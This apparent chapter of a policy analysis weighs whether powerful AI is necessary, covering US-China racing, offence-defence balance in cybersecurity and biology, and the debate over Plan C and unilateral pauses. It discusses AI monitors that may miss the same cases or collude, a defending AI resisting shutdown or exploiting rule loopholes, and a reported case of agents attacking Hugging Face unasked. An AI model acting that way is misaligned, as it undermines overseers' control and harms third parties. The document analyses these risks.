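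So rivals can negotiate about AI, but none of these agreements limits how capable a system either country may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

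But China's speed depends partly on American decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers who are behind can train their models on a leading model's answers. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would therefore probably slow down too, at least until they caught up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic says Chinese labs are close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and reach American computing power through foreign data centres. If that is right, the United States could slow China by cutting off both, without speeding up its own development.

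*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei's argument that it would be worse if China built AGI first. It says that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. This is a fair point about China's present intentions. But a decisive strategic advantage would tempt any government to dominate others, and one that does not answer to voters or independent courts has less to restrain it. Who builds AGI first also matters only if they can control it, so the China argument weakens as a takeover by misaligned AGI becomes more likely.

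### Self-fulfilling races

Believing that somebody will build AGI anyway can help make it happen. In the trust game above, a country should hold back if its rival is more than 52% likely to do so. Suppose American officials put the chance that China will hold back at 60%. Experts then tell them that China will certainly build AGI, and their estimate drops to 40%. The United States starts to race, Chinese officials notice, and China races too. The experts appear to have been right, although neither country would have raced if both had kept to the first estimate.

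Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races may convince its rivals that they must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is no longer possible. But in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race whatever they expect of each other, and if nobody can stop AGI, beliefs make no difference to whether it arrives. The version of the premise most likely to be self-fulfilling is that people could stop AGI but won't.

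The history of the AI companies partly fits this pattern. Altman helped start OpenAI partly because he thought nobody could stop AI, and some of its staff later founded Anthropic. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor. But Google already owned DeepMind, and companies can make a lot of money from AI, so they would probably have competed even if nobody had thought AGI was inevitable.

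Governments may have gone through something similar. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular. The fear that China might reach AGI first then encouraged the United States to support its own companies' pursuit of AGI and, from October 2022, to impose sweeping export controls. For now, the controls make it harder for China to catch up, but they also give it a strong reason to develop chips that the United States cannot withhold.

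An offer of restraint can fail if it suits only one side. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. Such an agreement could mean that China accepts second place while it lasts, so mutual restraint might be worth only 6 to China instead of 8. With chances of catastrophe of 30% and 50%, racing alone is worth 7, and China would do better to race whatever the United States did. The United States would expect this and race too.

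## The premise that only powerful AI can defend against powerful AI

If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, everyone else needs protection from it. In the defence form of the necessity claim, that protection has to be AI of similar power, because people and ordinary security tools will be too slow or not clever enough. The evidence that defenders will need AI is much better than the evidence that their AI must be about as powerful as the attacker's.

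Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated the premise in a TIME interview. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun replied, according to Perrigo in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*. He expected "smarter, good AIs" to take down the badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

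Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, while nobody would have a similar monopoly on AI if companies let everyone download their models, as Meta did. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons too, though he also called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. Perrigo's objection is a good one, because LeCun expects good AIs to win by being smarter, and neither side's AI would be smarter if both could download the same model. Police also do much of their work after a crime and rely on fear of punishment to deter the next one. That would not help much against an engineered pandemic or an AI that does not fear punishment.

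LeCun did not need the claim that only powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, since he called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous". Amodei takes the danger seriously, but his more cautious phrase of November 2026, "among our best tools", allows for the possibility that the AI used for defense is weaker than the AI it defends against.

### What a defending AI would do

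The most developed defensive use of AI is in software. An AI searches a program's code for mistakes, tests whether an intruder could exploit them, writes a fix and checks that the program still works. Skilled people can do all of this, but there are few of them and a large program has millions of lines.

AI could also monitor other AI. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents, which together take far more actions in an hour than its employees could read in a year. A monitoring model could check those actions and stop an agent that, for example, opens a password file it doesn't need for its task. Employees would then review only the cases the monitor flags.

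AI might help defend against biological threats by spotting an unfamiliar pathogen in genetic data from hospital samples or sewage, or by flagging a suspicious order placed with a company that makes DNA. If an outbreak began, AI could help design a vaccine or drug.

### The offence-defence balance

Whether these uses make people safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Suppose a thief must spend £1,000 to break into a system that costs £500 to protect. If a new tool cuts the thief's cost to £100 and the owner's to £400, both save money, but the balance shifts towards offence. Evidence that AI helps defenders is therefore not enough to show that it makes people safer.

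Attackers often have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. In an invented example, a program contains 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender have equally good AI. Each AI searches independently and has the same probability, p, of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attack, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

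| Share of flaws each side's AI finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

As AI improves on both sides, the program first becomes less safe and then safer. When each AI finds half the flaws, the defender repairs about 50, but the attacker is almost certain to find one of the other 50. The risk falls again only when the defender finds nearly all the flaws. Supporters of the defence form are thinking of the bottom of this table and many critics are thinking of the middle, so both could be right at different times.

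The example also suggests that a defender's thoroughness matters more than having better AI than the attacker. If the attacker finds half the flaws, a defender who finds 99% of them still faces a 39% chance of a break-in. Finding 99.9% reduces that to 5%.

In practice the two searches would not be independent, because two copies of the same model tend to find the same flaws. This helps whoever searches first. A defender who gets the model three months early can repair the flaws an attacker would later find with it, so who gets access first can matter more than how good the model is.

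Defenders must also install fixes, not just find flaws. Suppose a software company publishes a fix and a hospital takes 45 days to install it, because staff must test it on machines that patients depend on. An attacker who needs 40 days to work out how to exploit the flaw has 5 days to strike. If AI reduces the attacker's work to 1 day, the attacker has 44 days. A smarter defending AI could do little about this unless it shortened the hospital's delay.

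### Giving defenders the first look

Anthropic tested the idea of early access in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Mythos Preview reduced one danger and created another. The flaws it found already existed, and each repair removed one that a human attacker might have found. But the ability to find and exploit so many of them cheaply was new. Much of the danger the programme was meant to avert came from models like Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and that such models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

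The programme makes most sense if other developers were about to reach the same level, and at least one was. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The two companies may not measure danger in the same way, but the dates suggest Anthropic was at most about five months ahead. Defenders had longer than that before attackers could use such a model freely, because OpenAI restricted access too.

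On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, wrote in an open letter that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they said organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the signatories predicted that attacks would become more frequent and more complex as companies keep building models that can both attack and defend. They also argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

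Several of these companies sell AI or security products, so they benefit when customers worry about attacks. But the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a similar warning in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged leaders to use AI deliberately for defence and to make sure that existing safeguards would hold in a real incident. A hospital can check its safeguards without AI, for instance by practising how to restore its records after an attack.

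Nobody can observe the attacks that Project Glasswing prevented, so its benefit is hard to measure. The project does show that defenders did not need AGI for this work. Mythos Preview was far better than most people at finding flaws, but it did not have to match the best humans in every field, which is the standard Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set for AGI. But it was a general-purpose model, not a specialised security tool, so a supporter of the claim could fairly argue that companies got it by trying to build broadly capable AI.

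### Proving that software is safe

Repairing flaws one at a time doesn't solve the defender's problem in the table, because there may always be another for the attacker to find. Formal verification can avoid this by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing, whatever input it receives. Engineers have seldom used it because it takes so long. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

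In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, showed that AI can formally verify software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that they did this because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and the standard defences are no longer enough. They used Claude on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that programmers reuse.

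The researchers started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. A fuzz test can reveal a bug but cannot show that there are none, because nobody can try every input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers automatically turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. Claude then had to prove the statement for the compiled program, which is the set of instructions the machine runs.

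The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. No human team would write proofs this long by hand, but a proof checker, an ordinary program that follows fixed logical rules, can check them line by line. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

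The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 entry points into the libraries and to a mathematical model of one kind of processor, running Linux. A real machine may differ from the model. The proofs also don't prevent an employee from giving a password to a criminal over the phone.

Of the three cases from 2026, this one averted the most danger and created the least. The bugs Claude found could have helped attackers, but Claude also prepared the repairs, and a completed proof helps only the defender. The case also counts against the idea that defenders need AI as powerful as the attacker's. If the proof is correct and the machine behaves like the model used in the proof, even a superintelligence cannot find an input that crashes the program, because none exists. A weaker AI can therefore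 build a defence against this kind of attack that a much stronger AI cannot break.

Supporters of the defence form can reply that a stronger AI would look for another route, such as a fault in the hardware or a gullible employee. Mathematicians can prove things about code but not about people, so verification reduces but does not eliminate the places where defenders must be as clever as attackers.

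### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent it, has long given defenders a similar advantage. A cheap phone can encrypt a message that the world's largest computers cannot decrypt. But most of this security depends on mathematical problems that people believe, and have not proved, to be hard.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to take several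 more years to finish moving their own systems to those standards, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027.

They had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies also describe the threat as neither immediate nor widespread.

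Anthropic and OpenAI argued that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument depends on the premise that somebody will find the weaknesses anyway.

Whether AI averted a danger here depends partly on whether anyone already knew about the weaknesses, which are in the mathematics and, as the companies wrote, have always existed. If a hostile government had found them years ago, the discovery exposed a danger that already existed. If nobody had, AI created dangerous knowledge, and every attacker learned from the announcement that there was something to look for. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified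 information can say whether the NSA knew. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also warns that a rushed defensive switch is more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems down.

Early access is complicated because the NSA is an attacker as well as a defender. It spies on foreign communications, so it may prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. Soghoian thinks the official process for weighing secrecy against public safety favours secrecy. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted a "first look" at future findings. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency has pushed back on reports that it asked the companies to pause.

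AI found these weaknesses, but the defence against them is mostly human work. Cryptographers designed the post-quantum standards because they were worried about quantum computers, and the US standards agency published the first of them in 2024, before AI could do research of this kind. Engineers still have to replace old cryptography in an enormous number of devices, a task that AI can help with but that does not require AGI. The standards were ready because people had prepared for a different danger, so the next weakness might have no existing defence.

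In July, researchers using Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that cryptographers had designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also describes an improved attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this, because the world was choosing new standards anyway. A weakness found in a proposal does little harm, but the same weakness found ten years later might affect every bank.

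### Why biology is harder

A software company can write a patch in hours and send it to a million computers overnight, but a new drug or vaccine has to pass tests for safety and effectiveness, then factories have to produce it and clinics have to deliver it. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He believes biological risks from AI may soon follow the risks to cybersecurity.

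Suppose designing a drug takes 3 years and approval takes 7. If AI reduces the design time to a week, the whole process still takes just over 7 years. Governments move faster in an emergency, but even then design is a small part of the delay. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, without AGI. American regulators authorised it in December, and it took many more months to vaccinate most of the people who wanted it.

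Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, such as animal tests for toxicity or trials to find the right dose. He says such reforms may also help with defence against biological weapons. If he is right, very capable AI could shorten testing as well as design, but only if regulators have agreed to rely on it. Someone would still have to manufacture the doses and persuade people to take them.

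The balance in biology therefore probably favours the attacker for longer than it does in software. That is a reason to prioritise measures that prevent an attack or work against any pathogen, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, which do not have to wait for AI. It also weakens the argument for building powerful AI soon for defence, because an AI that helps both sides equally at the design stage still leaves the defender with years of further work.

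### When the defender may be misaligned

The argument so far concerns attackers who are people using AI, and defenders whose AI does what they want. The defence form has a deeper problem if the danger is misaligned AI. Bengio writes that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. A developer who builds one as protection against misaligned AI may therefore add another misaligned AI. The police comparison fails here because hiring more police does not make a city safer if it cannot tell its police from its criminals.

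Bengio's account of how AI systems find loopholes suggests that defence may be an especially difficult job to give them. A developer gives the AI a goal and a set of safety rules, which are always incomplete. If the AI finds it hard to reach the goal within the rules, it is likely to look for a way to satisfy their letter but not their spirit. An AI told to protect a power grid from a brilliant attacker "without damaging anyone else's systems" faces this difficulty most of the time. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot protect the grid when it is off. In one real case, OpenAI's agents used their skill at breaking into systems to attack Hugging Face when nobody had asked them to.

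One reply is to rely on many AIs that restrain one another, much as OpenAI proposed in 2015. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past two monitors and 0.1% past three. But if all three come from the same company and learned from similar data, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second and third add nothing. If they share a goal that their developers did not intend, they might even help one another. Using models from different developers makes this less likely, although those developers often use similar methods.

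Bengio also doubts that a balance of power would last once there is superintelligence. He argues that two sides keep a bargain when neither is confident that it can defeat the other. If recursive self-improvement let one AI pull well ahead, the others could no longer restrain it. The many-AIs defence therefore works best when progress is gradual and several developers stay close in capability, which is roughly the opposite of what the guardian form requires.

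A better reply is to give the defending AI work that people can check without trusting it, as with the 123 libraries. Even if Claude had been careless or malicious, the proof checker would have rejected a false proof. People must still make sure that the statement Claude proved is the one they care about. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes human experts. But reading a theorem is much easier than reading 600,000 lines of proof.

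Engineers can test a repair to a program, though they might miss a subtle back door. Other defensive work is harder to check. There is little to test in a monitor's decision to ignore an agent, and when an AI fights off an attack in seconds, no one can review its actions until afterward. In these cases people would have to trust the AI. A more capable AI might do the work better, but its mistakes and deceptions would also be harder to notice. Defenders can already use AI with some confidence where they can check its results, and this work has not required AGI. The argument that they need AGI is strongest for fast, open-ended conflict with other AI, where a misaligned defender would do the most harm.

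## The premise that a careful developer should hold the lead

The lead form of the necessity claim requires only that a careful developer be ahead of more reckless ones. Supporters think a leading company can influence its rivals by example, or use its lead to make its most dangerous system safe before anyone else has one. The second idea caused a public dispute in autumn 2026, mostly among people who agree that AI could kill everyone.

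### Influence by example

Amodei calls influence by example a "Race to the Top", as distinct from a race to finish a safe AI first. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes apply similar pressure, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

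Amodei is judging his own company's influence, but some of the company's critics agree that it has influence. The pseudonymous critic CA23 writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in about August 2026, partly out of doubt that the company's existence had made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency.

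A company does not have to be in first place to have this influence. Amodei says in a footnote that it works for other companies too, though less powerfully. The Race to the Top is therefore a good reason to be a company that talented people want to join, but a weaker reason to be ahead. It also works best for practices that are cheap to copy. A rival might adopt a published testing method in a few weeks to please its recruits, but it is unlikely to give up six months of sales for them.

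### Spending a lead before release

Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised OpenAI's founding argument in 2015, described the other mechanism in *Against SURA* (31 October 2026). He sorts plans for surviving AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, which he hopes would last decades. People would use the pause to work on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or to find ways to make the pause permanent.

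Plan C is for a world with no global pause, where the race continues. It depends on companies that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. These companies agree to pause together, and the pause lasts as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that isn't alignment-pilled. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a "hopefully-aligned superintelligence" just before a racing company would beat them.

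Suppose two safety-minded companies could build superintelligence in January, and their nearest careless rival could do so in March. They stop in January, work on alignment for two months, and release their system just before the rival finishes. If the careless company had been in the lead, it would have released its system in January without the extra alignment work.

Alexander wants companies to save the pause for the end so that they can do alignment research with AI that is close to superintelligence. He thinks two months with such systems would be more useful than two months with weaker ones, so his plan relies partly on the research form of the claim. He calls the plan dangerous, with many subtle points to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a pause.

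Plan C and the Race to the Top can conflict. A company that wants to influence the industry publishes its methods and sells its best models, but rivals can then train their own models on the answers those models give, which shortens the lead that Plan C depends on. The company could protect its lead by keeping its best models private, but it would lose revenue and some of its influence.

### The dispute over stopping alone

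Alexander was writing against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as he describes it, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and their employees should quit, whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Safety-minded countries should likewise ban or heavily restrict AI development even if they expect other countries to carry on.

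He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT made the public take AI seriously, people in the field put more effort into Plan A. He thinks this shift was right but has gone too far. He says newcomers have never heard of Plan C, or suspect that it is a trick to distract them from Plan A. He worries most about proposals that would ruin Plan C while improving the chances of Plan A only slightly or not at all.

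In an example with invented numbers, a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. If the pause fails, the chance of survival is 40% with careful companies at the front and 20% without them. Humanity's overall chance is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%. If the careful companies shut down to draw attention to the danger, the shutdown would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to about 43% to make up for their absence. But if careful companies only improve survival from 4% to 5% when the pause fails, raising the chance of a pause from 20% to 21% would be enough. Two people who agree on the odds of a pause can therefore still disagree about SURA, because they disagree about how much good a careful company does without one.

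The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety measures such as monitoring and delay are expensive, and that companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he writes, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so he has less reason than Alexander to want a pause. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

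Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Alexander within two days in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes therefore depend on Plan C. He also accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans.

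But Mowshowitz denies that this tells any particular person what to do. If thousands of people already work at AI companies and only a few campaign for a pause, one more campaigner may be worth more than one more employee. He thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously do get attention. He also expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. For example, a company afraid of losing its researchers might give them more time and computing power for safety work.

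Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), accusing Alexander of attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. If the others do not follow, it resumes training. A company that paused in January and resumed in April would lose three months of its lead, which is a substantial loss but far less than giving up the race.

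Irving doubts that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, even though they would give up less. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom do that. For example, if OpenAI cancelled one large training run but continued its small experiments, it would be unclear whether Anthropic had to stop. Irving's point also counts against Plan C, in which a company must judge from the outside when its rivals are about to build superintelligence. The company loses the race if it guesses too late and wastes part of its lead if it guesses too early.

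The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose list of plans Alexander condensed, proposes a pause with a fallback. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the group's view that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Under this plan, if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless, development should resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead of China. Alexander's main complaint about SURA does not apply here, because the plan begins with a pause and covers what happens if the race continues.

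### The charge that Plan C is a nationalist race

On 28 November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a longer attack, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He compares Plan C with a post by an American tech entrepreneur that he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". He finds Alexander's tone much wiser but thinks the two plans are essentially the same. In both, he says, powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should speed up to have room for good deeds before the bad guys catch up.

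Buterin bases his objection on an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. A logical argument is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Buterin thinks Plan C isn't asymmetric, and racing does look symmetric, because a careless company can race at least as well as a careful one. If a developer in California and another in Beijing each adopted Plan C, believing itself to be the careful one, both would try to build up a lead and neither would agree to pause with the other. Plan C would then have helped cause the race it was meant to help people survive.

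Buterin's summary of Plan C differs from what Alexander wrote. In Buterin's version, the good companies "accelerate as fast as they can" from today. Alexander says only that the plan benefits if safety-minded companies are as far ahead as possible, which could also happen if their rivals slow down, for instance for lack of chips. Alexander also presents Plan C as a fallback for when a global pause fails, a condition Buterin's four-step summary omits. Buterin's last step is to release an "aligned" AI, while Alexander promises only a "hopefully-aligned" one. Still, a company that wants the longest possible lead and cannot slow its rivals has to speed up, so Buterin's version fairly predicts what such a company would do.

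As an alternative, Buterin wants more people to have defensive technology and openly downloadable AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). This would prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but attackers could download the same models.

Alexander answered Buterin with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. Alexander repeats that he wants everyone to pause or, failing that, the most safety-minded companies to pause. If both attempts fail, he does not think the better side should give up. He dislikes both American political parties, but would not ask the less bad one to withdraw and let the other win. He considers war evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.

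Pace offers analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens builds a second army to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people respond by building an equally deadly competitor that they plan to make safe once everyone has joined.

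The disagreement is over how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be, and how much more dangerous its presence makes everyone else's. Neither set of analogies can settle this, because each one assumes an answer. Ukraine's army is unlikely to destroy Ukraine by accident, while the second social network is by definition as deadly as the first.

### When joining the race reduces the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without the careful company. If the company joins the race, it has a 50% chance of winning, and its own AI carries a 20% risk. Let r be the risk if one of the others wins. The total risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × r, which is below 30% only if r is below 40%.

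If the extra competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk from 30% to 35%, the total risk is 27.5%, so the careful company was right to join. If their risk rises to 45%, the total is 32.5%, and the company has made the world more dangerous even though its AI is less than half as risky as anyone else's. In the Race to the Top, the company's example lowers the others' risk instead. If that risk falls to 25%, the total falls to 22.5%, and the company would have done some good even if it had no chance of winning.

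The 40% limit depends on how likely the company is to win and how safe its AI is. For a risk of 30% if the company stays out, the table gives the highest risk from the others at which joining still helps.

| Company's chance of winning | Its own risk is 10% | Its own risk is 20% | Its own risk is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| 25% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
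| 75% | 90% | 60% | 36% |

If a careful company is unlikely to win, entering the race does more harm than good if it makes the other companies even slightly less safe. This gives the company a strong reason to try to win. But trying harder usually means moving faster, which makes its own AI riskier and puts more pressure on its rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a competitor also usually raised the risk.

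Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has made the rest of the industry more dangerous, because its advances have pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement and Chinese developers have learned from its models. But Zarkesh is more concerned that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and China has held back cooperation.

The example assumes that somebody will build the AI, so it leaves out cooperation. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a halt that would reduce the risk to 5%. Without the careful company, the total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%. If the company joins the race and the risk from the other developers is 35%, a race carries a 27.5% risk. If the company's distrust of its rivals also halves the chance of a halt to 10%, the total is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 27.5%, or 25.25%, which is slightly higher than without the company because the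 lower chance of a halt outweighs the benefit of its care.

Zarkesh also gives a reason to doubt the 30%. Anthropic justifies its work largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so its own speed would be harder to defend if it thought better of its competitors. This gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of them, and Zarkesh admits not seeing the extent of this bias until after leaving. If the risk without Anthropic were 22%, joining would help only if it kept the others' risk below 24%.

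In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, says he does not know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a company's efforts to get governments to agree on a halt matter at least as much as the quality of its safety research.

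### Whether the developer makes a difference

Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that a careful company's superintelligence carries a 20% risk. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they write that people would normally need a lot of trial and error to solve a problem like alignment, but that superintelligence leaves no room for error. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction to which both contributed, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. If the risk is 97% with a careless developer and 95% with a careful one, who wins hardly matters compared with whether another competitor makes a halt less likely.

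It may well matter who develops the AI of 2026. CA23 considers it obvious that Anthropic's models are less "prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning they misbehave less in ordinary, visible ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, which fits this view, but one incident is weak evidence about the rest of what a company builds.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that today's models differ, since their claim is about superintelligence. A model that rarely misbehaves may have good aims, or it may have learned that misbehaviour is penalised. People can correct a 2026 model when they catch it misbehaving, but may not be able to correct a superintelligence. A company's good record with today's models is therefore weak evidence that its care would be enough for a superintelligence.

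Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if it requires much more than that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the more hopeful view without arguing for it. The 20% in the example depends on that view.

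### How long a lead would last

Even a company that knows how to use a lead needs a long enough one. CA23 argues that Anthropic, judging by its actions, is already following a plan much like Plan C. Under this plan, the company races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses to use its lead for alignment work. Finally, it lets the AI improve itself and gambles on a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AI. CA23 concedes that this is one of the few complete plans anyone has, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use.

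Amodei's own figures are a little more generous. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The length of the lead also depends on whom the careful company trusts. If Anthropic counts only itself as careful, its lead ends when OpenAI or Google catches up, perhaps within weeks. If it can agree on a pause with both of them, their joint lead ends when a Chinese developer catches up, which by Amodei's figures would rarely take more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic therefore loses much of the time that Plan C is supposed to provide if it distrusts its American rivals.

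Zarkesh thinks OpenAI's decision to publish its models' "perplexity losses", which measure how well a model predicts text, could build trust. Companies usually guard these figures because they reveal how fast a developer is improving. OpenAI published its own with no promise that others would do the same, and Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". Companies could use the figures to check that none of them was racing ahead during a pause. But the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits the company.

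Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small. A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short by the AI Futures Project's estimate and probably too short by Amodei's. Supporters of Plan C can reply that alignment research will go much faster with help from nearly superintelligent AI.

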